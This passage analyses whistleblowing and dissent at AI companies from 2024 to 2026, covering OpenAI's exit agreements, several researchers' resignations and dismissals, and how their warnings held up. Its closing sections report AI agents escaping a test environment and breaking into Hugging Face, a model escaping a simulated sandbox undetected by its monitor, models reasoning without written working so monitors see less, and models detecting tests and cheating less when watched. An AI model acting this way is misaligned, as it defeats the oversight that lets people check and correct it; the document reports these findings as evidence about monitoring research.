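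These results are bleaker than those of Dey and colleagues, whose whistleblowers took just over a year on average to find a new job. Kenny and colleagues recruited people through support groups and personal contacts, and suggest that these people may be better connected than most whistleblowers, so the study could understate the costs. It could also overstate them, since someone who quickly found a good job has less need of a support group. The study leaves out everyone who spoke up and kept their job.

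Winning in court doesn't always restore a whistleblower's career. Lukasz Krupski reported safety problems at Tesla and later won two legal cases, according to AIWI. He received about £10,000 in compensation but still had no job when AIWI published his story in 2026.

Finding good work seems to matter for mental health as well as income. People in the survey who said speaking up had led to a positive career change were over five times as likely to report better mental health as those who didn't. Better health could also be the cause, because people in good health find it easier to get a job.

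Money also affects how long a whistleblower carries on. Kenny and colleagues found that the expense led some people and their lawyers to seek a settlement rather than keep fighting the original wrongdoing. One interviewee called whistleblowing "an unpaid job", and about 40% of those who estimated their time had spent more than 1,000 hours on their case.

Case histories that cover only whistleblowers who persisted can make the people who first raise concerns look richer than they are. Suppose equal numbers of people with and without savings report a problem to their manager. Each must decide whether to continue after the manager ignores them, again after a regulator delays, and again after the company sues. If people with savings continue 80% of the time at each point and people without savings 50%, then 51% of those with savings and 12.5% of those without will persist through all three. About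 four-fifths of the people who persist will have savings, compared with half of those who first reported the problem.

### Help from lawyers, family, colleagues and journalists

All 58 interviewees stressed the importance of good legal help, but many couldn't get it. Kenny and colleagues found that those who got it were much more likely to succeed. Of the 40 survey respondents who estimated their legal costs, a quarter had spent more than £100,000, as Shultz did, and about two-fifths had spent £10,000 or less. Of the 48 who answered a question about help with fees, 21 had received some, mostly from lawyers who waived all or part of the bill. So people without savings can sometimes get a lawyer, as Cheung did, but they can't count on it.

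Many interviewees said that their partner's support had been critical. The study describes this mainly as emotional support and doesn't measure partners' income. A second salary would help, since a couple who earn equal amounts lose only half their income when one of them is dismissed. But having a partner can also give a whistleblower more to worry about. Some marriages broke down under the strain, and confidentiality rules prevented some people from telling their partner what was happening.

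Colleagues who have seen the same problem can make a warning more credible. Carreyrou told NPR that he couldn't have broken the Theranos story without Shultz, Cheung and Adam Rosendorff, a former director of the company's laboratory. He called the corroboration from Shultz and Cheung "absolutely critical". Their accounts weren't fully independent, because the two had discussed their concerns at work, but each had seen test results firsthand.

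Corroboration also helps whistleblowers trust their own judgement. After a manager, an executive and a board member all dismissed her concerns, Cheung began to wonder whether she was the problem. She stopped doubting herself when Carreyrou told her that others had raised the same concerns. Theranos had made such doubts more likely by restricting what departments could share with one another. It also tried to convince Shultz that he was on his own by claiming that 80% of the newspaper's information came from him.

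A journalist can bring scattered witnesses together in this way, but the witnesses have to trust the journalist to protect them. Cheung's name became widely known only after a court unsealed evidence she had given under subpoena in a lawsuit against Theranos. But some of the people Kenny and colleagues interviewed had accepted invitations from broadcasters, who then confronted them with a representative of their former employer. Several wished they had researched a reporter before making contact. Cheung did not have to choose a reporter because Carreyrou approached her, which she describes as the point where she got lucky.

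## Dissent inside AI companies from 2024 to 2026

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise to stay silent, whereas Theranos sent lawyers and private investigators after its former staff. Few insiders have publicly criticised a frontier AI company in any detail, and most of those who have are dissenters rather than whistleblowers. There are few enough of them to consider individually.

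### OpenAI's exit agreements

Employees who left OpenAI received termination papers that included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Kelsey Piper, the Vox reporter who revealed the agreement, wrote that even acknowledging it would violate it (quoted in Willison). Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested shares. AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024) describes this as a choice between giving up what could be millions of dollars and agreeing not to criticise the company.

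*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the company's non-disparagement agreements to at least 2017. The threat to employees' shares came later, because OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017 and had no shares to give. Signers also took on unlimited personal liability for any harm they later did to the company's finances or reputation.

Even without canceling shares, OpenAI could keep former employees from selling them, because it decided who could take part in tender offers. Departing employees also had little time to get advice. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days.

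Vested shares normally belong to the employee, so the threat surprised people who knew the industry. A California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called it "egregious and unusual".

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity" and would not do so if people refused to sign, according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He apologised for the contracts and wrote that he "did not know this was happening and I should have". Days later, Vox published documents that cast doubt on his claim not to have known. According to Gizmodo, they showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers giving the company power over former employees' shares. Altman had signed one set in April 2023. A chief executive may sign company papers without studying every clause, so his signature doesn't settle what he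 knew.

Altman's point that OpenAI never took anyone's shares is weak evidence that the threat to take them was harmless, because a company doesn't have to carry out a threat that works.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked as a governance researcher at OpenAI from 2022 until he quit in April 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). He refused to sign the exit agreement. Gantt values his shares at about $1.7 million, while Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*) value them at nearly $2 million.

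By Kokotajlo's own account, the shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth. If they were worth $1.7 million to $2 million, losing them would have left the family with about $300,000 to $350,000. The family could have lived on that for a few years, and he could expect to find other work, but he was not rich enough to ignore the loss. On the logarithmic scale, losing 85% of one's wealth is a felt loss of 1.9, compared with 1.61 for the employee in the earlier example who would lose $2 million out of $2.5 million.

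OpenAI backed down within days of the first Vox report. It wrote to former employees, saying it had not cancelled any vested shares and would not, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the company had likewise promised not to disparage them. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage for the reversal. Kokotajlo therefore kept his shares, but he expected to lose them when he refused to sign, so his refusal is still good evidence that he was sincere.

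*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* considers it likely that most people signed. The small number of other publicly known refusals supports this, because anyone who refused was free to say so, while those who signed had promised not to mention the agreement. One former employee wanted to announce that OpenAI had released them, then noticed that they were still bound not to reveal what it had released them from and had to ask the company for permission.

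Some of these people may have kept quiet for reasons other than money. A former employee who had signed later wrote that the financial penalties had never affected their decisions. They thought confidentiality agreements did more to prevent criticism, as did informal penalties such as making life harder for a critic's friends still at the company. OpenAI's retreat left both in place, and Kokotajlo remained bound by a confidentiality agreement.

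### Other departures in 2024

Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on the long-term safety of very capable AI, and that about 16 were left by August 2024. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest, though he could not speak for everyone's reasons. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about the risks was crucial.

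If Kokotajlo's figures are right, the group lost almost half its members within months. That is high even for a company whose rivals are always hiring, but the number alone doesn't show how many left out of concern. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the control of future AI systems, was unusually direct when he resigned in May, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike was well known in his field and joined Anthropic later that month, so he had excellent job prospects elsewhere.

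OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, another safety researcher, in the spring of 2024. *OpenAI #8*, a post on the blog thezvi, gives his account. He had sent the board a memo criticising the company's security, and human resources gave him an official warning for it. The main reason OpenAI gave for later dismissing him was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. But Aschenbrenner says the company also told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the memo. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

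Miles Brundage, who led a team on preparing for more advanced AI, left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years. According to Fortune (2024), he said the company had increasingly limited what he could publish. He also expected to be more persuasive at a non-profit, because people often dismiss warnings from the industry as hype. He probably had vested shares by then, and he was senior enough to find work easily, but he still thought he had to leave to be believed. In the earlier inequality, leaving raised G, the good his warnings could do, and removed the risk of being fired.

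Suchir Balaji was a whistleblower in the narrower sense because he accused OpenAI of breaking copyright law. Gantt notes that he died by suicide months later.

### Who signed the Right to Warn letter

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It asked companies to support open criticism and not to punish people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

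VentureBeat counted 13 signers of the letter: 11 from OpenAI, one current DeepMind researcher who had previously worked at Anthropic, and one former DeepMind researcher. *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reports that six of the 13 were anonymous.

| Signers | Named | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|
| Current OpenAI employees | 0 | 4 |
| Former OpenAI employees | 5 | 2 |
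| Current Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |
| Former Google DeepMind employees | 1 | 0 |

All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, while five of the seven who had left gave theirs. If anonymity were unrelated to employment status, the chance that all four would be among the six anonymous OpenAI signers would be about 5% (21 in 462). The sample is small, but it fits the theory that people speak more freely once they have no job to lose.

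The one current employee who signed by name worked for Google, which is publicly traded. Its staff can sell vested shares without waiting for a tender offer, so they depend less on the company's goodwill. One signature is too little evidence to tell whether this made a difference.

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* gives reasons why current OpenAI staff might keep quiet or stay anonymous. Most are employed at will and would lose valuable future payouts if the company dismissed them. OpenAI's internal reporting channels run through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint became a dispute. In July 2024, insiders complained that the company's confidentiality terms seemed to require staff to get permission before going to a regulator. OpenAI replied that it had never tried to stop anyone from going to a regulator. It published its whistleblowing policy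 that October.

Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signers had called the company reckless but offered few details. The signers said confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. Readers could not tell whether they were withholding specific evidence or had only a general worry. Anonymity made this harder to judge, because outsiders did not know which models the four current employees had worked on.

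### Letters with more signatures

Former staff have continued to act in groups. In 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal judge to let them submit a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which they accused of abandoning its non-profit roots. Less than two weeks later, former employees signed an open letter about OpenAI's plans to restructure. Fortune lists nine of them, five of whom had joined the brief. Two of those five, Kokotajlo and Jacob Hilton, had also signed the Right to Warn letter. Adding up the signatures on all three documents would therefore overstate how many people had spoken out.

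In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, more than a thousand staff from leading AI companies signed a letter calling for "pacing", which means slowing the development of the most advanced systems so that safety work can catch up, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

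Signing with a thousand others is much safer than signing with twelve. Suppose companies would dismiss five signers of any letter before bad publicity deterred them from dismissing more. Each of 13 signers would face a 38% chance of dismissal, compared with 0.5% for each of 1,000. Some executives had also called for a slowdown, so employees who signed the letter weren't necessarily opposing their own management.

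The letter shows that many employees had concerns and would express them when the risk was low. But it contained a policy request rather than inside information, and people willing to sign a request with a thousand colleagues may not be willing to report a test result on their own.

### Dismissals at OpenAI and xAI

Kokotajlo chose to put his shares at risk. An employee who complains after being dismissed has also lost something, but did not risk it by making that complaint, and may want revenge. An employee's actions while still employed are therefore better evidence of sincerity than the loss itself.

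In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues write that in the preceding weeks she had raised child-safety concerns and objected to a risky product launch. The product was an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised, and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She flatly denied this.

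The order of events fits retaliation, but it would be the same if she had both objected to the launch and committed the misconduct. Sayidali and colleagues, who want Congress to pass a whistleblower law, think almost nobody could prove that the dismissal was retaliation. As an executive, she probably had valuable shares and good contacts. But an accusation of discrimination could worry a future employer even if it was false, and her savings wouldn't repair the damage to her reputation.

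Devin Kim had found a prominent new job before he sued his former employer, Musk's company xAI. He had joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and soon received a leadership position. In the lawsuit, Kim says he repeatedly complained that xAI was neglecting safety, particularly for its chatbot Grok. He says Jimmy Ba, a co-founder and his supervisor, rejected the safety measures he proposed, even though Musk expected the company to test its models properly. Ba dismissed him in September 2025, just before he was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

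Kim filed the lawsuit in a California court in June 2026, about nine months after his dismissal. A week earlier, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, had announced him as its president. The suit accuses xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, of retaliation and wrongful discharge. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The public account of these events is therefore largely Kim's.

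He filed three days before SpaceX was due to sell shares to the public. A company about to list has more reason than usual to settle an embarrassing claim, so a sceptic could see the timing as a bid for money, though a sincere employee with a good lawyer might have chosen the same week.

In the complaint, Kim's lawyers also present the safety concern as a legal one, arguing that xAI's neglect "virtually guaranteed" that it would commit unlawful acts, from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Most state laws protect only people who report a legal violation, so arguing only that Grok was dangerous might not have been enough.

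### A resignation two months before vesting

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 with a post on X. He wrote that AI developers sincerely think the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the post had more than 115 million views by the time Coxon spoke to Axios.

Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months. He told Mills that employees' shares begin to vest after six, so he left with none and no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". The size of his grant isn't public. If it had been 48,000 shares, like Elena's, and vested evenly over four years, he would have received 6,000 shares by staying two more months. Those would have been worth about $500,000 at Anthropic's listing price of $83 that November.

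His warning was a general one, and he had not found an emergency that he needed to expose. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that pressure to race would lead it to cut corners in future. He also worried that models were becoming harder to monitor and could often tell when someone was testing them. Giving up the shares makes his sincerity more convincing, because he could have kept some of them by waiting two months until November, when his concerns would probably have been just as true.

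But Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made it easier for him to leave Anthropic with nothing. Their value isn't public either. The shares also gave him a stake in a competitor, which would be a stronger reason to doubt his motives if he had criticised only Anthropic. His warning covered the whole industry, and if it led governments to restrict AI development, his OpenAI shares would probably lose value too.

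Mills notes that other researchers, particularly from Google, had resigned over safety after years of work, when their stock had presumably vested. Coxon, by contrast, left Anthropic after four months, before he had built up a stake, so the company had no vested shares of his to threaten. Shultz and Cheung also left Theranos early, each within a year. But four months is a short time to learn how a company makes decisions, though Coxon had also worked at OpenAI.

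Coxon is a dissenter by the definitions used here because he didn't accuse Anthropic of any specific wrongdoing, though Axios called him a whistleblower in its headline. Without a specific accusation, the company also had little to deny.

### Three researchers dismissed in October 2026

On October 1, 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI had asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang, a programme manager on OpenAI's safety team, had coined the term "pacing".

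On October 8, the fired safety team members published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, urging the company to keep working with outside evaluators and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to a news site. They also said the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak.

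Each of them described a different explanation from the company.

| | What they say OpenAI told them | Their reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had communicated with METR in the wrong way | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing |
| Balesni | He had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply a leak | He never shared the company's intellectual property |
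| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | OpenAI gave her the access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not remove it when she asked |

OpenAI said a "thorough investigation" had established that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). In a memo to staff, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

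Both sides say that OpenAI gave the handling of information as its reason for the dismissals, but they disagree about whether that was the real reason. Wang doesn't deny that she still had access to the inbox. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. METR declined to comment.

OpenAI has not published the details of the violations. It may be protecting the privacy of other staff or preparing for a lawsuit, but it would also have reason to withhold the details if the violations were trivial. The three researchers need future employers to trust them with secrets, so they have a strong interest in denying a leak whether or not one happened.

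Comparing how OpenAI treated other staff who broke similar rules would be more informative than either side's statement, but only OpenAI has the records needed to do this. Suppose it had found 20 such employees in the past year. If it dismissed three of the four who worked closely with outside evaluators (75%) but only two of the other 16 (12.5%), the rule-breaking would look like an excuse. If it dismissed nearly all 20, OpenAI's account would be much more credible.

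Whatever the reason, colleagues can see that people whose work involved sharing information with outsiders lost their jobs over how they handled information. Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024 also involved a document he shared with outside researchers. An employee who can't tell which contacts are safe may avoid them all, even if OpenAI never intended that. Staff who help outside evaluators are particularly exposed because their job requires them to decide every day how much to disclose.

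### The cases side by side

The next table includes the people whose circumstances are at least partly known, and the four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter. A blank cell means the information isn't public or is too uncertain to include.

| Who | Employed or departed when they spoke publicly | Shares | Other wealth or job | Immigration status | Channel | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
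| Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Resigned | Vested; risked $1.7 million to nearly $2 million | About 15% of family wealth was not in the shares | | Refusal to sign, then press and open letters | OpenAI dropped the threat to vested shares |
| Aschenbrenner, OpenAI | Dismissed | | | | Memo to the board, then public account | OpenAI denies that his concerns led to his departure |
| Brundage, OpenAI | Resigning | | Planned to found or join a non-profit | | Public essay | Left to work with fewer constraints |
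| Four Right to Warn signers, OpenAI | Employed | | Job at OpenAI | | Anonymous open letter | |
| Safety executive, OpenAI | Dismissed | | | | Internal objection | Disputes OpenAI's reason |
| Kim, xAI | Dismissed | | President of a safety non-profit | | Internal complaints, then lawsuit | Sued in June 2026 |
| Coxon, Anthropic | Resigned | None vested; gave up his whole grant | Held OpenAI shares | | Public post and interviews | More than 115 million views |
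| Korbak, OpenAI | Dismissed | | | | Joint letter and posts | Disputes OpenAI's reason |
| Balesni, OpenAI | Dismissed | | | | Joint letter and posts | Disputes OpenAI's reason |
| Wang, OpenAI | Dismissed | | | | Joint letter and posts | Disputes OpenAI's reason |

The financial columns have too many gaps to show whether people with more money are more likely to speak. Only Kokotajlo's case has both a value for the shares and an estimate of the family's other assets. Coxon's OpenAI holding could be worth anything from a few months' salary to enough to retire on. Even complete figures for these people would leave out the colleagues who kept quiet.

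Employment status shows a clearer pattern. Nobody in the table publicly criticised their company under their own name while planning to stay there. People left first, announced their departure at the same time, lost their job or remained anonymous. Several had first raised concerns internally, so the public statement often came late in a longer dispute.

Many of them also worked on safety or policy. Their jobs put them close to the risks, and a network of non-profits hires people with their experience. Kim leads one of those organisations, and Brundage hoped to join or start one. A salesperson or a chip engineer with the same worry would find fewer employers who count a public warning in their favour. But safety staff are also more likely than other employees to have worried about AI before they joined, so their alarm may come less from what they saw inside the company.

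### Who is missing

The immigration column is empty because the public accounts don't mention anyone's status. Some of these people may have depended on a visa, so the cases can't show whether visa holders speak up less often than others.

The table also leaves out contractors who label data or test models, although they may see harmful outputs before anyone else does. It includes no one from Meta, Microsoft or any Chinese company, and people from DeepMind appear only among the signers of the letter. No one in the table is known to be in debt or supporting relatives.

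The table isn't enough evidence to conclude that fear kept all these groups silent. Suppose one in ten of the employees with serious concerns were contractors, and contractors spoke as readily as anyone else. A random list of 13 people would still include no contractors 25% of the time (0.9¹³), and the list would need 29 people to bring that chance below 5%. The 13 people in the table also aren't a random sample, since three lost their jobs together and five signed the Right to Warn letter.

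Some people are missing from the public record because speaking up worked. If a manager fixes a problem after an employee raises it privately, the employee has no reason to resign or call a reporter. Someone who reported confidentially to a regulator would also be missing, and the better that confidentiality is protected, the less likely outsiders are to hear of the case.

Journalists also choose whom to write about, and a researcher who resigns from OpenAI with a dramatic warning makes a better story than a contractor whose agency stops offering work. Fear may well have silenced some people in the missing groups, as it did among the Hispanic construction workers and the overseas NHS staff, but finding out would require knowing how many people in each group had concerns.

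## How AI employees' warnings have held up

Outsiders can now check some of what AI company insiders have said since 2024. They can use documents to settle claims about contracts or events. A company's later decisions can support or weaken a claim that it neglects safety, though people may interpret those decisions differently. Nobody can check a forecast of catastrophe before its date, but outsiders can check any earlier steps the forecaster predicted.

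| Warning | Date | Type of claim | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: OpenAI's security was too weak | 2023 | Judgement of security | Unresolved |
| OpenAI's exit papers threatened vested shares | May 2024 | Document | Confirmed |
| Leike: OpenAI put products ahead of safety | May 2024 | Judgement of priorities | Partly supported, and OpenAI disputes it |
| Kokotajlo: AI would probably start to automate its own development within a few years | April 2025 | Forecast | Early steps came somewhat later than predicted |
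| Coxon: models recognise tests and are harder to monitor | September 2026 | Test results | Largely confirmed |
| Coxon: AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | September 2026 | Forecast | Too early to check |

These six warnings can't show how often AI insiders are right. The sample is small and not random, and warnings that prove correct get more attention than those that don't. Even in a random sample, two confirmed warnings out of six would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%.

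### The exit agreement

The claim about OpenAI's exit papers was the easiest to check. Within days of the first Vox report, Altman acknowledged in a statement quoted by Pixel Envy that the papers had contained "a provision about potential equity cancellation". His statement and the leaked papers confirm the warning, whatever the motives of the people who gave it.

How much Altman knew is still in dispute. In an April 2025 court declaration, former OpenAI researcher Todor Markov said Altman had "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of the company's practices and his involvement in them (Fortune, 2025). Altman's signature on some of the papers supports the claim that he was involved, but not the claim that he lied.

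### Leike on OpenAI's priorities

Leike's complaint that safety had come second to products is harder to check. OpenAI announced his team, Superalignment, in 2023 and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. The next table lists later changes to OpenAI's safety teams. The first four come from The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* and the last from its *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

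| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment after both its leaders left |
| October 2024 | The AGI Readiness team ended when Brundage resigned |
| February 2026 | OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment, Superalignment's successor, after 16 months |
| July 2026 | OpenAI put its safety teams under a research executive, and its head of safety systems left |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI disbanded Preparedness, which assessed catastrophic risks, according to the Financial Times |

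OpenAI denies disbanding Preparedness. It says experienced leaders, who all report to its head of safety, cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI. The Financial Times also reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over this work, so the newspaper and OpenAI agree on much of what happened.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that he wanted the July merger to give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics reply that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a release.

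OpenAI slowed development of its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company called critical. This is the strongest evidence on OpenAI's side, because somebody there could evidently still hold a model back after the reorganisation.

Repeated changes to the safety teams are to be expected if Leike was right, but organisation charts don't show how much weight a company gives to safety. Records of how much computing power the teams received, or how often they delayed a launch, would be better evidence. In September 2026, OpenAI conceded a related point about the whole industry, saying that companies had not solved their safety problems well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*).

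### Aschenbrenner on security

Aschenbrenner says he warned in a 2023 memo that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign actors from stealing its models or its most important research secrets. The memo isn't public, so outsiders can't compare its details with later events.

OpenAI did have a serious security failure three years later. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. But this was a failure to contain models, while Aschenbrenner was worried about theft by outsiders. It is also weak evidence of how good OpenAI's security was in 2023.

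Aschenbrenner's warning can be compared more directly with a judgement from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Kokotajlo now works. The group wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that if a company soon trained an AI able to replace its human researchers, China could probably steal the training method and might be able to steal the model itself. This agrees with Aschenbrenner, but it comes from people with similar concerns, one of whom also left OpenAI. No theft of OpenAI's models is publicly known, but that doesn't refute the warning, because a successful thief would want to keep the theft secret.

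### Kokotajlo's forecasts

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which companies automate programming and then AI research, leading to AI far more capable than people. In one of its two endings, AI wipes out humanity. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought 2027 was the single most likely year for the crucial advances, but that a later date was more likely than not.

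Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the AI 2027 scenario's quantitative predictions for 2025 with what happened. They estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. A year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months at 65% of the pace and 16 months at 75%.

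Some individual predictions were much further off. The scenario predicted that the best score on a test of fixing software problems would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, while its annual revenue of about $20 billion was slightly higher than the predicted $18 billion.

The overall score was 58% to 66% when averaged by category and 75% when averaged across individual predictions. One graph in the original forecast also showed the wrong trajectory for the length of programming task that AI can complete. Actual progress was only 0.66 times as fast as the published trajectory, but 1.04 times as fast as the one the authors had intended to show. Since they were grading their own work, an outside assessment would be more convincing.

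*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups of forecasters and rated *AI 2027* among the most accurate. Todd's estimate that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario came from Kokotajlo's group, so it isn't independent support. But he also noted that the scenario projected the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI more than any other group.

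Kokotajlo has changed his forecast dates as evidence arrived. In April 2026, he moved his median date for AI that a company would choose over all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of this at less than 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They now expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027.

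The forecasts therefore overestimated the pace of progress at first, but may prove more accurate than they looked in February. All these scores concern speed and scale, so they make Kokotajlo more credible about when powerful AI might arrive but provide almost no evidence about whether people will lose control of it.

### Coxon on tests and monitoring

Coxon told Mills that AI models "know when they're being tested". Mills also paraphrases him as saying that models are becoming harder to monitor. About three months later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, published evidence on both claims.

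AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concluded that several of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. Developers often use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning, so a model that can solve hard problems without writing anything down gives the reviewer less to read.

The first two rows of the next table are AISI results from 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an account on a Chinese news site. The third contains Anthropic's own figures, as quoted in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

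| Measure | Earlier models | Recent model |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest maths problem solved without written working, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes | About 40 minutes (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Attempts to escape a weak simulated sandbox that succeeded without setting off an alarm | Under 15% | 45% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |
| Audit transcripts in which awareness of a test affected a choice | 32% to 36% | 43% (Claude Mythos 5.2) |

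AISI told the models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can do. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs and escaped undetected in 45% of the rest, or about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI used a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

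The companies have reported similar findings themselves. According to 凤凰网科技, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon model was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also says its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

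This evidence largely confirms Coxon's claim, although the word "know" is too strong. Models can also mistake the real world for a test. In several cybersecurity exercises that were mistakenly connected to the internet, Anthropic's models discounted signs that they were attacking real systems. One uploaded a malicious software package that ended up on 15 outside systems, according to Gonzales.

The effect of this awareness on a model's behaviour is less certain. Cheema argues that Anthropic has not measured its size or direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment that gives a tentative answer for one task that tempts models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions included a sentence identifying the task as part of a benchmark. With the same sentence, the previous version's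 rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

The testing problem Coxon described was already public. In May 2026, AISI published a paper on the loss of oversight. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that a research lab had found Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones. Specialists therefore learned little from Coxon's statements about testing, but his post brought the problem to a much larger audience.

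### Shared beliefs among safety staff

Coxon's forecast that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade is about future systems. Gonzales reports that Coxon doesn't think today's AI threatens civilisation. Coxon also said that the people building AI share his fear, and outsiders can partly check that claim.

Two of his former colleagues agreed under their own names while still working at Anthropic, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads research on alignment (making AI act as people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads work on overseeing advanced AI, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best", so they were not attacking their employer as Leike had attacked OpenAI.

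Two people who chose to reply to a post can't show what thousands of employees think. Their views also aren't independent, since they work on related problems at the same company and have probably seen many of the same results. An anonymous survey that recorded rank could easily test Marks's claim about seniority.

Critics see a wider network behind such agreement. Goldman reported their complaint that organisations with ties to effective altruism fund much of the research on extinction risk. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives priority to threats to humanity's survival. People who meet through such a network may repeat one another's arguments until a guess looks like a consensus.

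Shared beliefs could explain why several people make similar forecasts, and perhaps why they judge a company's priorities harshly, but not AISI's test results or the signatures on OpenAI's exit papers. Kokotajlo makes the same criticism of the companies. He told Goldman that majority opinion and financial incentives shape which views seem reasonable inside the companies, so it was no surprise that each one thought humanity would benefit if it won the race.

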